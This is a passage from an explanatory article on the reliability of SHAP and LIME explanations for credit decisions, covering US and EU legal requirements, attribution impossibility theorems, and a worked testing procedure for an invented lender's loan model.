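| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 28 | 8 |
| Debts | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |

The main reason is payment history under one method and debts under the other, and a lender may lawfully give either. For a score that adds up points, each factor's shortfall is its Shapley value with the sign reversed. The two methods differ only in their background data. Lenders may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either one's, but the interpretation doesn't define "substantially similar".

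The Bureau once gave more specific guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders who use them must be able to check their accuracy. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that reason was inaccurate.

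The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and they appear on CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), leaves open whether the Bureau will restore any of the documents, but says the Bureau should not enforce or rely on them in the meantime. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The Bureau amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit.

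### What European law requires

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

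In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. If the company communicated a different result from the one it used, it must explain the difference.

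An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It suggested that a national court could accept information on the extent to which a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

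The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A newer right in the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. It took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for a person to review the assessment.

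Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for these systems, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

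The right may not help loan applicants yet. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027. Even after that date, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive are likely to matter more to borrowers.

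None of these laws sets a test or pass mark for stability or fidelity. The closest are Regulation B's requirement of accuracy and the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied". The laws also don't specify what a lender should do if rerunning SHAP changes the main reason, as happened to two-thirds of the borrowers in one of Hwang and colleagues' datasets.

### The same attribution with opposite advice

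Suppose a credit score depends on one feature, such as the number of credit accounts, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The background data are spread evenly over that range, and the applicant's value is 0.5. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's output for the applicant minus the average output over the background data.

Consider two possible models, $f(t)=t$ and $g(t)=-1.5(t-0.25)^2$:

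| | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output at 0.5 (the applicant) | 0.5 | −0.094 |
| Output at 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| Average output | 0 | −0.594 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The applicant should open more accounts under model f and close some under model g, but the attribution is 0.5 in both cases. Knowing the score wouldn't necessarily help the applicant tell which to do, because adding 0.594 to every output of g would give both models the same average and the same score for this applicant without changing the attribution.

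The attribution would also do well on the earlier checks. It is exact, so every run gives 0.5. If a tester removes the feature by averaging over the background data, the output falls by 0.5 in both models. Replacing the feature with its mean of 0 distinguishes the models, since the output of f falls by 0.5 while the output of g doesn't change. But a tester who saw no change for g might conclude that the number of accounts didn't matter.

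### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- It is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the applicant's value and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
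- Some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the applicant is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem concerns someone who uses the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as rising or falling near the applicant's value. Let specificity be the lowest probability of recognising a rising model, over all the rising models in the class, and sensitivity the same for falling models. Then, for every decision rule,

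$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that the attributions cannot tell apart:

1. Take a model that depends only on the feature in question and rises near the applicant's value.
2. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is the output at the applicant's value minus the average output. All other features get zero.
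3. Change the model's outputs far from the applicant until the average gives whatever attribution is wanted. The behaviour near the applicant stays the same.
4. Build a falling model with the same attribution in the same way.

Any rule that uses only the attributions must treat these two models alike. If it outputs "falling" with probability $p$, it is correct for the falling model with probability $p$ and for the rising model with probability $1-p$, and these two probabilities add up to 1.

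The theorem by Caraker and colleagues, discussed earlier, concerned retrained models that rank features differently. Here, an exact explanation of the one model the lender used can mislead the applicant.

### How far the theorem applies in practice

The theorem covers the worst case. It shows that SHAP isn't guaranteed to point in the right direction without further knowledge of the model, but SHAP may still do so for a typical applicant.

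Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance, using models of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. With $n=2$ and background data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the rate is about 30 per cent. The result requires a background mean of zero, but the printed statement omits this condition. If the background values are 1 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest, the rate is only 15 per cent.

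They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight tabular or image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether higher or lower values gave a higher output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction about as well as random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

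This experiment may underestimate what a careful reader can learn from SHAP. Its decision rule predicted that raising a feature would help if the feature's attribution was above a threshold. But in a linear model where higher income raises the score, an applicant with a low income gets a negative attribution for income, even though raising that income would help. A reader who compared the applicant's income with the average would predict this correctly, while the experiment's rule would often get it wrong. This weakness doesn't affect the theorem, which covers any rule, including one that takes the applicant's values into account.

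*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) raises a different objection, that the theorem relies on complex functions and offers no clear way forward. It presents a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead. The criticism is only partly fair, because both functions in the example above are simple, and Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend an alternative, querying the model directly.

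### Finding out which change would help

One solution is for the lender to train the model so that the score can never fall as income rises. Applicants then know the direction of income's effect before they see an explanation. Common software for tree models supports such constraints. The attribution still doesn't show how much a raise would help, because the score may be flat near the applicant's income and steep elsewhere.

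The lender can also answer that question by querying the model directly, changing one entry in the application, running the model again and recording the new score. In the example, outputs at 0.4 and 0.6 are enough to tell the two models apart, because f rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while g falls from −0.034 to −0.184. Testing 20 values for each of ten features takes 200 predictions, compared with about 100,000 for one of Hwang and colleagues' Kernel SHAP explanations with ten features. But as in removal tests, changing one entry at a time can miss interactions and create unrealistic applicants.

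A counterfactual explanation reports a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the idea in 2018, and it closely matches the Court of Justice's suggestion. Formally, the lender looks for the altered application $x'$ that is closest to the original $x$ and still passes:

$$\min_{x'}\ \operatorname{distance}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge \text{pass mark}$$

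Suppose an applicant is 6 points short of the score needed for approval. Each $1,000 of extra income adds 1.5 points, and each $1,000 less debt adds 2. They would pass with $4,000 more income, with $3,000 less debt, or with $2,000 more income and $1,500 less debt. All three statements are true, and which one the applicant receives depends on how the explanation method defines the distance between the current application and a changed one. A lender can avoid this arbitrary choice by listing several options.

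An auditor needs only one prediction to check a counterfactual. That prediction doesn't establish that a larger improvement would also work. If the model's output jumps at many points, an applicant might be approved after reducing their debt by $3,000 but refused after reducing it by $4,000. The lender should test larger changes before giving the advice and state how long it will honour the result, because retraining the model could invalidate it.

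A counterfactual also can't replace the reasons that US law requires. The principal reason for a refusal might be a missed payment, which the applicant can't undo, while the most practical way to get approved might be to reduce their debts. A US lender that wants to help applicants therefore needs to give them both the reasons and a counterfactual.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

A lender benefits from giving reasons that are hard to dispute, while the applicant may want grounds to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the two sides' interests conflict in this way.

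They argue that the lender selects the model, the explanation method, the background data and settings such as the kernel width, and that each choice can change the reasons. There is usually no single correct explanation to compare the result with. In the scorecard example, a lender that expected complaints about its payment records could make debts the main reason, without reporting any incorrect numbers, by comparing applicants with those who had just passed.

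An outside auditor can recompute the explanation, but this only confirms that the lender used the method it named. The auditor needs access to the model to judge whether the reasons describe it well. Bordt and colleagues point out that an auditor with such access could examine the model's decisions without relying on the explanation.

A regulator could reduce the conflict by prescribing one method and one background dataset for every lender. Lenders would lose the freedom to choose favourable reasons, but an applicant still couldn't tell from a feature's SHAP value whether raising or lowering that feature would improve their chance of approval. Prescribing settings also wouldn't stop a dishonest lender from building a system whose explanations conceal how it makes decisions.

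These concerns are weaker when the person producing the explanation and the person using it have the same interests. An engineer looking for errors in their own model gains nothing from a flattering explanation and can try several methods to see whether they reveal different problems.

### Which models have informative explanations

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns one question about one feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* whether an explanation narrows down the possible models at all. They start with all the models that an outsider considers plausible and keep those consistent with the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random patterns.

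Suppose an outsider knows only that a lender's model is a smooth function. Learning that a feature's attribution for one applicant is 0.5 doesn't help them predict anyone else's score, because the smooth functions consistent with that attribution can produce almost any pattern of scores for other applicants. If the outsider knows that the model is linear, and the applicant's value for the feature differs from the average, the same attribution determines the feature's coefficient, which applies to every applicant.

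Günther and colleagues proved that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and that SHAP is uninformative for the class of decision trees. The result for trees matters to lenders because exact TreeSHAP removes sampling error but not this limitation.

Von Luxburg is scheduled to speak about these results and the AI Act in December 2026 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference (NeurIPS, 2026). In the abstract, von Luxburg concludes that most widely used post-hoc explanations are informative only if the model is already simple, and questions their use for complex models in a legal context. Von Luxburg proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to the explanations. For a loan, that might be a verified statement that the score rises steadily as debts fall from $10,000 to $5,000.

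This standard is stricter than some applicants need. A borrower who learns that paying off $3,000 would secure the loan has the information they wanted, even though this counterfactual reveals almost nothing about how a complex model treats other people. That limitation matters more to a regulator, who needs to know how the model treats everyone.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends that lenders and courts use models that people can understand directly. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because an explanation that did would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

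Rudin also rejects the assumption that complex models are necessarily more accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, predicts rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Florida, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

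For credit, a natural candidate is a generalised additive model:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how many points a feature adds at each value. Both models in the accounts example have this form, with one curve each. The theorem limits only what people can learn from attributions. An applicant who sees just the attribution of 0.5 can't tell the two models apart, but one who sees the curve knows whether to open or close accounts.

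The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's team entered an additive model for credit risk in a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

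Visani and colleagues' Italian data appear to show the opposite, since boosted trees beat logistic regression. But logistic regression with straight-line effects is one of the least flexible interpretable models, and an additive model with curved effects might have closed some of the gap. A lender can find out whether it would lose accuracy only by testing good interpretable models on its own data. Even a small loss could matter, because it could lead to more refusals for people who would have repaid and more loans to people who can't.

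Another objection is that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build. Rudin accepts this, and also that companies profit from keeping a model secret. Some lenders also fear that applicants will game a published score. This concern is reasonable for features that people can change without becoming better borrowers, such as the time of day they apply. It is less convincing for debts, because applicants would have to owe less to improve their score.

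People may also understand a transparent model less well than its designers expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants found it easier to work out what a transparent model with few features would predict, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. A loan officer looking at 20 curves on a screen might have the same difficulty.

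Interpretability also doesn't determine which model a lender should use. The two lending models, one relying on salary and the other on bank deposits, were both linear and equally easy to read, but they produced different reasons for the same applicant. Publishing both formulas would show the difference, but the lender would still have to justify its choice.

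## A test procedure for one loan model

A lender with a trained model has to decide which checks to run, in what order, and what to do when one fails. Identifying the purpose of the explanation first saves work, because some purposes require fewer checks. Setting the cut-offs before seeing any results stops the lender from choosing ones its explanations happen to pass.

1. State who will use the explanation and what claim it has to support.
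2. Fix the explanation method, the background data and the settings.
3. Choose the instances and write down the cut-offs.
4. Rerun the explainer with new seeds on the same trained model.
5. Compare the top-k sets and rankings with a null model.
6. Check the local R-squared of any LIME explanation.
7. Remove the top features, using two different replacement values.
8. Retrain the model if the claim goes beyond this one model.
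9. Report the explanation, weaken it or withhold it.

The lender in the following example is invented, and so are all its results.

### The claim and the settings

The lender uses a neural network with eight features to predict each applicant's risk of default, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.30. It wants to tell refused applicants which features raised their predicted risk the most, compared with applicants in general. This claim covers only one decision by one model. To find out what the applicant should change, the lender would have to query the model directly.

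The lender chooses Kernel SHAP, with 100 background rows drawn at random from 20,000 past applications for each run. The model's eight features have only 256 subsets, and Kernel SHAP evaluates them all, so the runs differ only in their background rows. For comparison, the lender will also run LIME with two kernel widths recorded in advance. It also records that both methods explain the probability of default rather than its log-odds, since feature rankings can differ between the two scales.

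### Choosing applicants and cut-offs

The claim is about refused applicants, so the lender draws 200 of them at random from the past year. A sample of all applicants would be mostly people who never receive the explanation. The lender also picks 30 unusual cases by hand, such as people just above the threshold or with extreme incomes. These cases help find faults, but including them in the averages would distort the failure rate.

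Even a test on 200 applicants can miss a rare problem. If none of them failed, the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate would still be 1.9 per cent, or 190 people a year for a lender that refuses 10,000 a year.

The lender then writes down its cut-offs:

- It names a feature as the main reason only if the 95 per cent interval for how often that feature leads lies entirely above 80 per cent. The same rule applies to a place in the top three.
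- If a feature fails, the lender averages all the runs once and checks whether the gap to the next feature is clearly above zero.
- LIME's typical error must be at most half the applicant's distance from the refusal threshold.
- Removing the top two features must lower the risk more than removing any other pair, with both replacement values.

The 80 per cent cut-off is a judgement about how often a rerun may give an applicant a different main reason, and another lender could reasonably be stricter. Whatever cut-offs it chooses, the lender should also publish the results that fail them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports such failures for a model trained on 26,064 loan applications. The model's calibration error was 0.117, above the protocol's limit of 0.05. Slightly disturbing the inputs moved the prediction by 0.078 on average, also above the limit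 of 0.05.

The measures also have to fit the claim. Only repeated runs on the same applicant can show whether an attribution's sign is stable. Pratama and Tseng call income's attribution unstable because its most common sign appeared in only 53 per cent of applicants. But a perfectly linear model would also give a split near half, because income would raise the predicted risk of people with below-average incomes and lower everyone else's.

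### How many runs to make

One applicant in the sample has a predicted risk of 0.42, compared with an average of 0.12 over the background data. The lender explains this prediction 20 times:

| Feature | Average attribution | Runs in first place | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.110 | 16 | 20 |
| Debts | +0.095 | 4 | 20 |
| Loan amount | +0.050 | 0 | 11 |
| Income | +0.045 | 0 | 9 |
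| Savings | +0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Time in job | −0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of accounts | −0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Missed payments came first in 80 per cent of these runs, but the rate over all possible runs could be quite different. The Wilson interval estimates its range and remains reliable for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs, it is

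$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent. The interval narrows slowly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs | Runs in first place | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38–96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |

Five runs are too few for a decision about one applicant. They give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs are not independent, so they contain no more information than the five runs. A feature that ranks first in 80 per cent of all possible runs will rank first in all five about a third of the time, making the explanation look perfectly stable.

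If a feature ranks first in all $n$ runs, the lower end of the interval is $n/(n+3.84)$. This exceeds 80 per cent with at least 16 runs and 90 per cent with at least 35. Twenty runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for the lender's cut-off. For 200 applicants, they require about 100 million predictions, which is feasible for a small network.

The missed payments feature fails the cut-off for now because its interval starts at 58 per cent. Missed payments and debts both pass the rule for the top three because they appeared there in all 20 runs.

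### Comparing the runs with null models

The top-three set contained loan amount in 11 runs and income in the other 9. Of the 190 pairs of runs, 91 had identical sets and 99 shared two features, so the mean Jaccard index is 0.74. Random lists of three from eight features would average 0.26, which is easy to exceed.

A more useful null model keeps the first two features fixed and chooses the third at random, with equal odds for loan amount and income. Its expected index is 0.75, almost the same as the observed 0.74, so the observed index is consistent with two stable reasons and an arbitrary third.

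For the ranking, the lender uses the Mallows model, as Hwang and colleagues did for their SHAP reruns. Under this model, when $q$ is 0.1, the main reason ranks first in 90 per cent of runs, and two runs have different top reasons 18 per cent of the time. The top reasons differed in 64 of the 190 pairs of runs for the applicant, or 34 per cent.

This apparent failure could be bad luck. In about 13 per cent of sets of 20 runs from this null model, the main reason would rank first 16 times or fewer. The lender should therefore simulate many sets of 20 runs and count how often a set does as badly as the real one.

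### Sampling more and reporting ties

The lender can get a better estimate by averaging the 20 runs it already has. Because Kernel SHAP evaluated every subset, this average gives the same attributions as one run with all 2,000 background rows. The gap between two leading features had a standard deviation of 0.018 across single runs. For the average of 20 runs, this falls to 0.018/√20, or 0.004.

The gap between missed payments and debts is then 0.015 ± 0.008, so missed payments is the main reason. The gap between loan amount and income is 0.005 ± 0.008, so their order is still unknown.

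*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* gives a formula for the sample size needed to separate two features:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\Delta}\right)^2\bigl(s_i^2+s_j^2\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between their attributions and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples. The formula assumes that the method samples each feature separately. Kernel SHAP uses the same background rows for all features, so the variance of the difference replaces the sum. A standard deviation of 0.018 with 100 rows means 0.18 for a single row. The lender needs about 550 rows to separate missed payments from debts and about 5,000 to separate loan amount from income.

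Adding rows and retesting until the result is clear would be a mistake. The paper warns that repeated testing makes false findings more likely, and describes a sequential test that corrects for this. The hypothetical lender avoids the problem by deciding in advance to average the runs only once.

Some rankings may remain uncertain at any practical sample size. When the same researchers tested Shapley explanations of 30 German loan applications, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of them at the 5 per cent level. In such cases, the lender can list the tied features together and say they counted about equally. An auditor or other expert user may prefer the attributions with their intervals.

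Averaging the runs identifies a clear main reason for 172 of the lender's 200 applicants and leaves 21 with a tie for first place. For the other 7, the attributions vary so much that no feature reliably belongs in the top three. In the worst case, five of the eight features each came first in at least one run. The lender should report these 7 separately, because a mean over 200 applicants would barely reflect them. Based on these 7, the estimated failure rate among all refused applicants is between 2 and 7 per cent.

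### Checking the explanation against the model

LIME's surrogate has a local R-squared of 0.38 for the applicant in the table when it uses the wider of its two kernels. Nearby predictions have a standard deviation of 0.09, so the surrogate's typical error is 0.09 × √0.62, or 0.07. The applicant's risk is 0.12 above the threshold, and the lender allows an error of half that margin, or 0.06, so this explanation fails.

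With the narrower kernel, R-squared is 0.71 and nearby predictions vary by only 0.06, so the typical error is 0.03. This explanation passes, and missed payments and debts are its top two features in all 20 LIME runs.

The lender runs two versions of the removal test. The first replaces features with values from random applicants and averages the predictions. This version favours SHAP, which treats absent features the same way. The second replaces features with the median values of approved applicants.

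| Features removed | Fall in risk, random applicants' values | Fall in risk, approved applicants' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and debts | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Next most influential pair | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Loan amount alone | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Income alone | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Eight features form only 28 pairs, so the lender can test them all. The pair that SHAP ranked highest has the largest effect with both replacements. The order of loan amount and income depends on the replacement, which is another reason to report them together. With more features, the lender would compare the top pair with a random sample of other pairs.

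### Whether to retrain

The letter explains a decision by the deployed model, so the lender doesn't need to retrain anything. Retraining would be necessary if the lender also wanted to tell the applicant that missed payments will still be the main obstacle next year, after the next update.

Suppose the lender trains 20 more networks with new model seeds, keeping the training data and background rows the same, and missed payments ranks first in 13 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is 43 to 82 per cent. The letter about the past decision is still correct, but the prediction about next year is poorly supported.

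A claim about what causes default needs even more evidence. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations from equally accurate models with the process that generated the data. The more the models' explanations agreed, the better they matched that process, with correlations of up to 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between retrained models is therefore informative, but even a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

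### Writing the letter or withholding the explanation

The letter can name missed payments as the main reason, then debts, then loan amount and income with about equal weight. Four is the most reasons that US guidance recommends giving.

The lender should not send a SHAP list to the seven applicants without a stable explanation. It still has a legal duty to give reasons, so it needs another way to make the decision. A loan officer could, for example, use a simple scorecard whose points supply the reasons directly.

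Turning attributions into sentences can also introduce errors. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the attributions for an applicant who wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income. Loan amount had by far the largest attribution, but the generated text omitted it. The text also listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as causes of the predicted risk, although all three had lowered it. The language model always output the most likely next word, so rerunning it would have produced the same wrong text.

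This was a single case, so we can't tell from it how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks. Every feature in the text must be among those supplied, the direction stated for it must match its attribution, and the text must mention the most important feature. If any check fails, the lender uses a fixed template instead.

### Whether agreement between LIME and SHAP is evidence

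In the example, LIME and SHAP picked the same top two features. Many practitioners look for this kind of confirmation. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers increased LIME's sample until its explanations stopped changing noticeably, and Kernel SHAP evaluated every subset of the features.

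Attribution methods can rank features differently because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model lowers the predicted risk by 0.05 for each standard deviation of income and raises it by 0.02 for each standard deviation of debts. An applicant has an average income and debts two standard deviations above average. LIME without bins reports the coefficients, −0.05 and +0.02, and ranks income first. SHAP reports 0 for income and +0.04 for debts. Both are correct, since LIME measures how the prediction responds to a change in each feature, while SHAP measures how the applicant's difference from the average affects the prediction. For a linear model, multiplying each LIME coefficient by the applicant's distance from that feature's average, in standard deviations, makes the two comparable.

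Agreement between methods can also be misleading. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that agreement between TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME is evidence against an error specific to one method, because they rest on different assumptions. This is reasonable for LIME and SHAP, but TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP estimate the same Shapley values if they use the same background data, so their agreement then mostly confirms that the values were calculated correctly.

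Kernel SHAP and LIME also share the weakness of querying the model on unrealistic combinations of features. For the earlier model with two records of the same income, both methods would report large, opposite effects that cancel for every real applicant. In Krishna and colleagues' results on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but this may also reflect shared assumptions, because both worked with the same image patches.

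Agreement also depends on which part of the list the lender compares. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, LIME and SHAP shared 8 of their top 10 features out of 17. Random lists would share at least that many about 5 per cent of the time. But the methods shared only one of their top three features, and random lists would share at least one 46 per cent of the time. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. Pratama and Tseng advise against averaging two such rankings, because the result depends on how the scores are scaled and may match neither method.

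Sarpong and Commey suggest a sequence of checks for when two methods disagree. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. The user then compares how the methods treat absent features and what background data they use, and finally measures the sampling error against a run with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these steps is a real disagreement between the methods. Few practitioners work this way. Of 14 practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' survey who had met disagreements in their work, 7 relied on personal rules such as a favourite method, 5 had no clear way to decide, and 2 suggested measures such as fidelity.

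### What a single score hides

Nine steps produce many numbers, and managers often want just one. The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), from *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, is a recent candidate. It adds slight random noise to an applicant's numerical features 20 times and compares the explanations:

$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\frac1K\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

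Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the attribution of feature $j$, $x'_k$ is one of the $K$ noisy copies, and the weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 for the top feature, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A score of 1 means the noise changed nothing. The index measures robustness rather than stability across explainer seeds. The main experiments used exact TreeSHAP.

On German loan data, four tree-based models had mean scores between 0.89 and 0.97. On data about employees leaving a company, one model averaged about 0.70 after its developers balanced the training data with artificial records. Individual scores for that model ranged from 0 to 0.89, so some explanations had changed completely, which could not be seen from the mean alone.

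The index can also miss the change that matters most to an applicant. The paper treats scores above 0.8 as highly credible. If the noise swapped the attributions of missed payments and debts in every copy, the invented applicant's score would still be 0.88, even though the main reason had changed. Raising every attribution by 20 per cent would give a lower score, 0.80, without changing the letter.

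The noise may be unrealistic because the published algorithm rescales the features first, then adds noise in proportion to each rescaled value. If the rescaling sets the average to zero, a nearly average income gets almost no noise.

The researchers compared CIES with an unweighted version and found that CIES scored significantly higher in all 24 configurations. This shows only that the two scores differ, although the researchers take it as proof that CIES is better at telling explanations apart. CIES results also differed sharply from those of a measure based on the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input. CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, averaged 0.92 on CIES and 0.31 on the other measure.

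A composite score is still useful for finding the applicants who need a closer look, as long as the lender also reports the measures that make up the score. The invented lender's summary could state how many applicants had a settled main reason, how many had ties, how many failed and how bad the worst case was.

### Toolkits and a reporting checklist

Software can do much of the calculation. Quantus, a Python toolkit aimed mainly at neural networks, implements dozens of measures of fidelity, robustness and other properties. OpenXAI provides datasets, including some about credit, as well as trained models and measures for comparing explanation methods.

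For logistic regression, OpenXAI can test an explanation against a known answer, the model's own coefficients. This test favours methods that report coefficients. SHAP, for example, would score lower for giving an average income an attribution of zero, even though that is the correct Shapley value. Neither toolkit can determine what the lender wants to claim or how much instability an applicant should accept.

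Sarpong and Commey's checklist, from July 2026, covers the documentation. It asks authors to report ten items:

- the model and the output being explained
- what counts as a feature
- the background data
- how the method treats absent features
- the sampling design
- the mathematical properties that the method guarantees
- the sampling budget, seeds and uncertainty
- a randomisation check
- at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability
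- the known weaknesses that apply

The example report for a credit model has two gaps that are easy to miss. It states that exact TreeSHAP with 1,000 background rows has no sampling error, but the rows are themselves a sample, so drawing another 1,000 could change the ranking. It also gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no stability measure, although the checklist asks for both.

The checklist makes an explanation easier to reproduce, but it has no items for cut-offs set in advance or for the worst cases. A lender could fill in all ten items for an explanation that changes on every run. The hypothetical lender would therefore add its written cut-offs and the results for the seven applicants whose explanations it withheld.
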